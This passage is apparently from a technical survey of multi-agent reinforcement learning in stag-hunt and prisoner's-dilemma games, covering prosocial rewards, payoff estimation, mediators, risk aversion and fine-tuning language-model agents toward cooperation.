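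In the same game, altruism may therefore benefit a designer who can steer the agents but increases the risk for one who leaves them to learn alone. The first two columns cover players that have settled on fixed actions, but Chen and colleagues prove that the bound for linear congestion games also limits the average cost of no-regret learners for weights up to one half.

Altruistic players might never settle. Hoefer and Skopalik show in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* that congestion games with altruists often have no equilibrium in fixed actions, although one always exists if delays are linear.

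### Finding out which game the agents are playing

In a longer game, nobody hands the designer a payoff matrix. Leibo and colleagues estimate one from trained agents:

1. Train some agents under conditions that favour cooperation and others under conditions that favour defection.
2. Use a measure of behaviour to check which policies cooperate and which defect.
3. Let pairs of these policies play the game of interest in all four combinations.
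4. Average the rewards for each combination until the estimates stop changing.

The experiments used two games, Gathering and Wolfpack. In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can temporarily remove each other with a beam, so frequent use of the beam counts as defection. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and get more reward if both are nearby when one catches it, so hunting alone counts as defection.

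The designer can then check the estimates for two motives to defect. Leibo and colleagues call c − h greed, because it is what an agent gains by defecting on a cooperator. They call m − g fear, because it is what an agent loses by cooperating with a defector. If mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, than cooperating alone and than taking turns to exploit each other, these two differences identify the game:

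| Greed (c − h) | Fear (m − g) | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Positive | Stag hunt |
| Positive | Positive | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Positive | Negative | Chicken |

When Gathering was a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of chicken, although it sounds like a stag hunt. Which game it produced depended on the bonus for hunting together and how close the second wolf had to be to earn it. A designer who changes such a setting should estimate the payoff matrix again.

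The designer can also compare c + g with 2m to see whether a team reward would remove mutual defection. If the agents have different roles, the designer needs a separate set of four payoffs for each agent to see whether they prefer the same equilibrium.

Small errors in these estimates can make a stag hunt look like a prisoner's dilemma. In the running example, h exceeds c by only 1. Suppose the reward in each episode varies with a standard deviation of 5, and the designer averages 100 independent episodes for each combination. The estimated difference then has a standard error of about 0.7, so the designer has roughly an 8% chance of making this mistake. With 400 episodes, the chance falls to about 0.2%.

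With 100 episodes, an error range of two standard errors around the estimate of h − c includes both a prisoner's dilemma and stag hunts with a hunting threshold as low as 0.74, even when the estimate is exactly right. The designer can't safely use such an estimate to choose a prosocial weight or decide when to withdraw payments.

More episodes don't help if the trained policies are unusual, so the designer should train several agents of each kind and check whether the inequalities still hold when some are left out.

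The matrix also leaves out how hard each policy is to learn. In Leibo and colleagues' experiments, agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering, where aiming the beam takes skill, but less in Wolfpack, where hunting together takes skill. The matrix would not show this difference, even when both games had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

The matrix may also omit a better way to defect, because it covers only the policies that the designer trained. To look for one, the designer can freeze a cooperative agent and let a selfish partner keep learning against it with the original rewards. If the partner learns to defect and earns more than h, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, even if it is one in the matrix.

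## Testing the result with more players, longer games and language models

An added reward that leads two agents to hunt together may fail in a larger group, where one agent's choice affects only part of what the others earn. It may also fail in a longer game, because the agents must catch the stag together at least a few times before they can learn that it is worthwhile.

### One prosocial agent among five

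Peysakhovich and Lerer trained groups of five policy-gradient learners on two networks. In each round, each agent chose one action and played it in a stag hunt against every agent it was connected to. In the star network, a central agent played with the other four, which didn't play with one another. In the fully connected network, all five agents played with one another.

When only the central agent of the star network was prosocial, the whole group was much more likely to learn to hunt. In the fully connected network, a single prosocial agent had little influence, and even several didn't always help.

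The running example suggests two reasons for the difference. Suppose each agent receives the average reward from its games, and a prosocial agent gives half its weight to its own reward and half to the average reward of the other four.

| Position of the prosocial agent | How often its neighbours must hunt before it prefers to hunt | How often a selfish neighbour's other partners must hunt, once the prosocial agent always hunts |
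|---|---|---|
| One of a pair | 44% | No other partners |
| Centre of the star | 44% | No other partners |
| Outer agent of the star | 82% | 83% |
| Fully connected network | 70% | 83% |

The first reason is that the prosocial agent is less willing to hunt in the fully connected network. Joining a hunting partner raises that partner's reward by 8 in a pair, but by only 2 in the fully connected network, where each agent averages its reward over four games. If a share q of the neighbours hunt, the agent prefers to hunt when (8q − 7) + 2q is positive, so q must be above 0.7. In the star, the central agent still raises a hunting partner's reward by 8, because the outer agents play no other games.

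The second reason is that the other agents have less reason to follow. A selfish agent in the fully connected network hunts only if it expects at least 7/8 of its neighbours to hunt. If one of its four neighbours always hunts, the other three must each hunt with a probability p such that (1 + 3p)/4 is at least 7/8, which lowers the required probability only from 87.5% to 83%. With two reliable hunters, the remaining neighbours need to hunt 75% of the time, and with three, 50%. In the star, an outer agent's only neighbour is the centre, so hunting carries no risk if it can rely on the centre to hunt.

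The designer could have the prosocial agent weight all five rewards equally. In the fully connected network, this lowers the agent's threshold back to 44%, but its own reward is then only a fifth of what it learns from.

This weighting makes an agent most willing to hunt, but it also most slows its learning about everything else, because it adds more of the noise that Peysakhovich and Lerer warn about. Suppose an agent's action affects only its own reward, and all five rewards vary independently by the same amount. Averaging the five divides the effect of the action by 5 but the noise only by √5, so the agent needs five times as many rounds to detect the effect as it would using its own reward alone. With half the weight on its own reward and half on the average of the others, it needs only 1.25 times as many.

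### When one forager can spoil the hunt

One agent has even less influence if the group catches the stag only when everyone hunts. Suppose each agent gets 2 if all hunt, −6 if it hunts and anyone else forages, and 1 if it forages. Hunting is then worthwhile only if the probability that all the others hunt is at least 7/8.

| Group size | How often each of the others must hunt | The same, if one of them always hunts | Chance that all the others hunt if each does so half the time | The same, if one of them always hunts |
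|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.5% | Already satisfied | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | 96.7% | 95.6% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 98.5% | 98.3% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

In the last two columns, a reliable hunter always doubles the chance of success. This makes success certain in a pair but makes little difference in a group of ten. Wang and colleagues likewise found that groups of three or four were less likely than pairs to end up hunting, with or without gifts.

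Peysakhovich and Lerer tested this kind of problem in a weak-link game, similar to the effort game that van Huyck and colleagues ran with students. Each of five agents chose an effort from 0 to 5 and received A times the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. The groups were poor at coordinating on the highest effort even when all five agents were prosocial and A was high.

Raising effort by one level lowers a selfish agent's reward by 1 and adds A only if the other four have all chosen at least the new level. The agent gains on average only if the probability of this is above 1/A. The prosocial agents in this experiment combined their own reward with the average reward of all five. With equal weights, the extra effort lowers the combined reward by 0.6 instead of 1, because the average falls by only 0.2 when one agent works harder. The required probability is then 0.6/A.

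This improvement is modest compared with the problem. If A is 5, a prosocial agent needs a 12% chance instead of the 20% a selfish one needs. If the other four agents start by choosing their effort at random, the chance that they all choose at least 3 is 6%, and the chance that they all choose 5 is 1 in 1,296. Prosocial agents would therefore start by moving towards an effort of 2, and selfish ones towards 1. For the highest effort to be the best first choice, A would have to be about 780 for prosocial agents and 1,296 for selfish ones.

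A mediator that can pay every agent doesn't depend on one agent's example. Huang and colleagues tested informative payments in a ten-agent game where the mediator counted a success only when all ten chose a particular action. Each agent started with a one-third probability of choosing it, so at first all ten did so together about once in 59,000 rounds. The experiment shows that a mediator can lead ten agents to the same action, but it didn't test whether a mediator can persuade them to take a risk, because they earned nothing from the game itself and had nothing to lose by choosing that action alone.

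### Games in which agents have to find the hunt

Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained pairs of agents in four longer games. They compared pairs in which neither, one or both agents had a prosocial weight of 0.5.

| Game | Safe behaviour | Risky cooperation | Effect of prosocial rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov Stag Hunt | Collect plants worth 1 | Step on the stag together for 5 each, with a penalty for doing so alone | Little with one prosocial agent |
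| Harvest | Pick young plants worth 1 to the picker | Wait until a plant is ripe and worth 2 to both agents | Clear with one prosocial agent, but weak when the risk was extremely high |
| Escalation | Stop early | Keep stepping onto the lit square together | Gradual improvement |
| Escalation Pong | Let the ball drop early | Keep the rally going | Gradual improvement |

In Harvest, which is a different game from the apple-picking one of the same name, plants appear at random on a five-by-five grid, ripen after a random time and eventually die. An agent that waits for a plant to ripen risks losing it to a partner that picks it young.

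Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute the difference between Harvest and the Markov Stag Hunt to exploration. In Harvest, agents that move at random often step on ripe plants and learn how much the plants are worth. If one agent then learns to wait for plants to ripen, its partner easily learns to do the same.

In the Markov Stag Hunt, the stag chases the nearer agent. The agents discover the joint hunt only if the other agent happens to move onto the same square as the stag and the chased agent at the same moment. Much more often, the chased agent meets the stag alone and takes the penalty, so it learns to stay away from the stag, even if it is prosocial. If both agents are prosocial, each has a reason to join a partner that would otherwise take the penalty alone.

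If the second agent is equally likely to be on any of the 25 squares, which is a rough approximation of early training, an agent that meets the stag is alone 24 times out of 25. Its average reward from these meetings is negative if the penalty is above 5/24, or about 0.2. A prosocial weight of 0.5 halves the penalty in the agent's objective, which raises this limit only to about 0.4. Even a selfish agent would hunt at any penalty if it knew its partner was coming.

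The rewards in Harvest also suit a single prosocial agent better than those in the Markov Stag Hunt. Suppose an agent is next to a young plant that its partner may take before it ripens. A selfish agent should wait only if the plant is more likely than not to ripen, because waiting gives up a certain reward of 1 for a possible 2. An agent that counts both players' rewards equally loses nothing if its partner takes the plant, so it should wait even if the partner is very impatient. In the Markov Stag Hunt, an agent that meets the stag alone takes a penalty that benefits nobody.

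Escalation is the lit-square game that Tang and colleagues later used. Each step together earns both agents 1 and raises the penalty for being left behind. Suppose the penalty is 1 per completed step, and there is none if both leave together. Looking only one step ahead, a selfish agent should continue after T steps if its partner will do so with a probability of at least T/(T + 1). With a prosocial weight of 0.5, the requirement is half as high:

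| Completed steps | Selfish agent | Prosocial agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 80% | 40% |
| 9 | 90% | 45% |

The confidence a selfish agent needs that its partner will cooperate rises towards certainty, while the confidence a prosocial agent needs never exceeds one half. This helps explain why the agents' rewards changed gradually with the penalty and the prosocial weight. A pair can stop after any number of steps, so a slightly larger weight can lead to a slightly longer streak. In Harvest and the Markov Stag Hunt, by contrast, agents mainly choose between always cooperating and never cooperating.

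Escalation Pong, a version of the video game, applies the same idea to agents that see only pixels. Both agents earn 1 for each hit, and when one misses the ball, the other takes a penalty that grows with the length of the rally. Prosocial rewards helped here too, although the agents had to learn to control the paddle as well as to cooperate.

### Steering agents from their behaviour

In a longer game, a mediator may not have access to the probabilities with which agents choose their actions, especially if each agent's policy is a neural network with thousands of parameters. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a mediator whose only input was the agents' recent actions.

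The test used a three-by-three grid with a stag in one corner and hares in the opposite one. The two agents started in the other corners, two moves from either target. They earned 0.25 each for reaching the stag together and 0.1 each for reaching the hares together. An agent that reached the hares alone earned 0.2 while the other got nothing, and reaching the stag alone earned nothing. After every catch the agents returned to their starting corners, so they could make up to eight catches in an episode of 16 moves.

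At each step of the steering process, the mediator received 256 recent episodes and chose eight payments, four for each agent. Which payment an agent received depended on whether it reached the stag or the hares, and whether it did so with its partner. The agents learned to hunt the stag when they received these payments, but learned to go for the hares otherwise. The published results are averages over five mediators, each of which took about 48 hours to train on one graphics card.

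The experiment shows that a mediator doesn't always need access to the agents' parameters. But the underlying game was simple, despite the images and neural networks. If each trip counts as one round, the payoffs are those of Huang and colleagues' earlier stag hunt divided by 20, and the hunting threshold is again 2/3. Giving a lone hunter slightly more than 0.1 as insurance would make the stag the better choice whatever the partner did.

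The mediator could also see, on nearly every trip, which target each agent had chosen, so it didn't face the problem Zhang and colleagues identified in games where some players never get to show whether they would have hunted. Because Huang and colleagues trained the mediator on the same kind of learner it later steered, the result doesn't show how well it would steer other kinds.

### The same rewards in eight environments

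Payoffs alone don't determine whether agents learn to hunt the stag together. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) trained selfish agents in eight versions of a five-by-five stag hunt with identical rewards. The agents got 25 each for catching the stag together, 2 for a plant and −1 for meeting the stag alone. The versions differed in whether the agents and the stag started in fixed or random places, and whether the stag followed the nearest agent or moved at random.

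The agents learned to hunt together, at least sometimes, in all four versions where the stag followed them. In three of the four where it moved at random, they settled on foraging. Yasir and colleagues attribute this to greater complexity, but the number of random elements can't be the whole explanation, because the agents learned to hunt together when both the stag's movement and its starting place were random, but not when only its movement was.

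By the usual definition, hunting is the risk-dominant equilibrium here, although Yasir and colleagues give that label to foraging. With these rewards the hunting threshold is 3/26, or about 12%, so hunting is much the better choice against a partner that hunts half the time. The researchers also estimated the payoffs with Leibo and colleagues' method, which gave thresholds between 10% and 19% in the three difficult versions. With thresholds this low, an agent that already knew how to hunt would have needed little confidence that its partner would hunt too.

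A single learner that controlled both agents and maximised their combined reward failed to find the joint hunt in the same three versions. This is the most useful comparison for a designer, because it means a team reward would probably not have helped. Yasir and colleagues also searched for better training settings and trained for 12,000 iterations instead of 1,000, without success.

A temporary change to the rewards did work. For the first 500 iterations, Yasir and colleagues gave no reward for plants and deducted 0.5 from the agents' rewards per time step, so the agents could gain only by catching the stag. They then restored the original rewards for another 500 iterations. The agents kept hunting together and earned far more than foragers. The trained hunters' average rewards imply that they caught the stag together in roughly 30% to 60% of episodes, depending on the version.

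This supports the approach of Tang and colleagues, who also trained agents in altered games before returning them to the original. In both cases the altered reward let the agents practise a skill they would otherwise have given up on. A bonus or insurance that only makes hunting less risky may not be enough if the agents rarely catch the stag.

### Changing the attitude to risk instead of the reward

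A designer can also influence which equilibrium the agents reach by changing how they learn. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, kept the rewards of a stag hunt fixed and varied how risk-averse the agents were. Their agents moved around a nine-by-nine grid, collected resources, and then met and received payoffs of 4 each for hunting stag together, 2 for hunting hare and 0 for hunting stag alone.

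The hunting threshold of this game is one half. For an agent that dislikes risk, it is higher. In one standard model, which the paper gives as an example, an agent with risk aversion a values an uncertain reward X at −(1/a)·log E[e^(−aX)], where E is the average over possible outcomes. Low rewards then count for more than they do in an ordinary average. Comparing this value for the stag with the certain 2 for the hare gives a threshold of

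p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−2a)).

When a is close to zero, the threshold is 50%. When a = 1, it is 88%, about the same as for a risk-neutral selfish agent in the running example. Making agents averse to risk therefore has the same effect on the threshold as lowering the payoff for hunting alone.

The experiment followed this pattern. The least risk-averse agents learned to hunt stag and earned about 60 as a team, while the most risk-averse hunted hare and earned about 20.

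Gonzales and colleagues then made one agent's partner depart from its trained behaviour some of the time. Agents that had learned to hunt stag lost a large share of the reward they earned with their normal partner, while agents that hunted hare kept most of theirs. But a team that hunts stag has to lose two thirds of its reward before it does worse than one that hunts hare, so an agent can be less robust by this relative measure and still earn more.

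In Overcooked, a game in which two agents prepare and deliver soup, risk aversion had a clearer advantage. Moderately risk-averse agents kept 60% to 80% of their reward when their partner behaved abnormally 30% of the time, while several other kinds of agent kept less than 40%. They also did well with partners they had never met, and moderate risk aversion reduced their reward only slightly with their usual partner. These results come from a change in the learning method, so they don't measure the effect of an added reward, but they are a reason for a designer to test trained agents with different partners.

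### Fine-tuning language models on moral rewards

Before a language model plays a stag hunt, it has already learned tendencies from text. Researchers can change these by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma 2, a small open model with about two billion parameters, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma that Babes and colleagues had used.

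The prompt gave the payoffs and the players' last moves but didn't name the game, and it called the actions "action1" and "action2". Tennant and colleagues compared several rewards:

- **Game reward:** the model's own payoff.
- **Utilitarian reward:** the sum of both players' payoffs, which is a team reward.
- **Deontological reward:** a penalty of 3 for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated, and otherwise zero.
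- **Combined reward:** the model's own payoff with the deontological penalty.

Neither of the moral rewards is potential-based.

Each model trained for 1,000 episodes against a partner that copied the model's previous move. Models learned to defect under the game reward and to cooperate under the utilitarian reward. Under the deontological reward, they almost stopped defecting against cooperators and came to prefer cooperation in general, although defecting against a defector carried no penalty. Models that trained on the game reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for the next 500 partly unlearned their selfish strategy.

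The researchers then renamed the actions and tested the models in four other games, including a repeated stag hunt, against a partner that chose at random. The utilitarian model almost always cooperated, regardless of the game or its partner's last move. The deontological model usually copied its partner's last move.

So cooperation carried over from the prisoner's dilemma to the stag hunt, but this doesn't show that the utilitarian model had learned to maximise the total payoff. Against a partner that hunts half the time, hunting is at least as good for the total as foraging, because a team reward never puts the threshold above one half. A model that calculates the total would therefore behave the same in this test as one that always picks the cooperative action.

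They did differ in another of the four games, where players get the highest total by taking the action labelled as defection. The utilitarian model kept cooperating and did especially badly. Tennant and colleagues suggest that it had learned a bias towards cooperation, because cooperation was always best in the game it trained on.

The models also learned to respond partly to the names themselves. Their behaviour changed when the researchers kept the names used in training but swapped their meanings. They tended to repeat their learned choices when unrelated prompts used the same names but gave no payoffs.

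Because a random partner never learns from the model's example, the stag hunt test also can't show whether a model trained on a moral reward would lead a learning partner to the cooperative equilibrium. Tennant and colleagues also scored the models by how far their total payoff fell below the highest possible, but in a stag hunt, a partner that forages half the time keeps this total low however well the model plays.

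More recent evidence suggests that the choice of training game matters. *Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 paper, reports that fine-tuning a language model on moral rewards in numerical games reduced its harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only when the model trained on repeated public goods games, where members of a group decide how much to contribute to a shared benefit, and not when it trained on pairwise games of reciprocity. The complexity of the training environment also had to match the model's ability. These results concern harmful actions, not stag hunts, but they are a reason to doubt that cooperation learned in a two-player prisoner's dilemma will carry over widely.

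### Shaping a partner without paying it

A language model can also learn to choose actions that influence what its partner learns, a method called opponent shaping. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested this with the same small Gemma model.

The researchers first trained pairs of ordinary learners in a repeated stag hunt. In nine of ten runs, both agents ended up hunting hare, and the average reward was 1.30. The researchers then replaced one learner with a shaper. The two agents played five episodes of 20 rounds each, and the ordinary learner updated its policy after each episode. The shaper saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after all five episodes, so its total reward included any benefit from what its partner learned during those episodes.

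In all five runs with a shaper, the agents learned to hunt stag together and earned about 3.96 each. Nine of the ten ordinary runs failed. If the shaper had made no difference, the chance of this split would be about 0.2%. The rewards came from the original stag hunt, so nobody had to withdraw a payment afterwards.

Shaping helped both agents in the stag hunt because the same outcome gave both their highest reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper used the same method to exploit its partner, earning 3.96 per round while the partner earned 0.10.

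Garcia Segura and colleagues then combined shaping with a changed reward. They raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma until mutual cooperation was the shaper's best outcome, but left the partner's payoffs alone. All runs ended in mutual cooperation. The shaper's average reward of 5.88 includes the added reward. Under the original payoffs, each agent got just under 3.

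Giving the shaper the sum of both payoffs worked much less well than giving it a bonus for mutual cooperation. The shaper ended up cooperating while its partner defected, as the earlier calculation predicts for one prosocial agent in this game. A shaper that receives the sum still gets 4 when its partner exploits it, whereas one that receives the bonus gets nothing and so has a stronger reason to get its partner to cooperate.

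Other studies change what language models can communicate or observe. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, found that letting agents send a one-word message raised cooperation in a four-player stag hunt from 0% to 48.3%. They also found that training agents on a series of increasingly complex games reduced payoffs by 27.4% in a public goods game with punishment, although a two-stage sequence helped Yasir and colleagues' agents.

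Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, varied which of ten agents could observe one another's past actions. Their stag hunt succeeded only if all ten took part, yet the agents coordinated well under almost any arrangement. The agents were copies of an existing language model that the researchers didn't train further, and their initial behaviour evidently favoured coordination much more than an untrained reinforcement learner's random choices would. Untrained learners would have almost no chance of succeeding in a ten-player hunt.

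### What to test before relying on an added reward

A designer first needs to show that the agents fail without the added reward. In Ilami and Heydari's stag hunt, almost any reward scheme would have appeared to work. The designer should then judge success by the original rewards, preferably after removing the added reward and letting the agents keep learning. Otherwise a figure like the shaper's 5.88 can make an outcome look twice as good as it is.

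The payoffs should also change between training and testing. Suppose hunting alone yields −2 in a stag hunt and the other payoffs are those of the running example. A bonus of 3 for hunting is then just enough to lower the threshold to zero. With the same bonus, the threshold is 50% if hunting alone yields −6 and 67% if it yields −10. Tests of language models should include games in which the action they learned to choose is the wrong one, and should rename the actions.

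New partners should include agents from separate training runs, agents that are still learning and agents that never adapt. In the running example, a good agent should stop hunting with a partner that forages more than an eighth of the time, so a test that counts every decision to forage as a failure would give higher scores to agents that hunt when they should forage.

The designer can then add players without changing the reward rule, and try the prosocial agents in different positions in the network. Each condition needs enough runs to reveal occasional failures. At the usual 95% confidence level, five successes in five runs are compatible with a method that works only 55% of the time, and showing that the method works at least 95% of the time would take 59 successes in a row.
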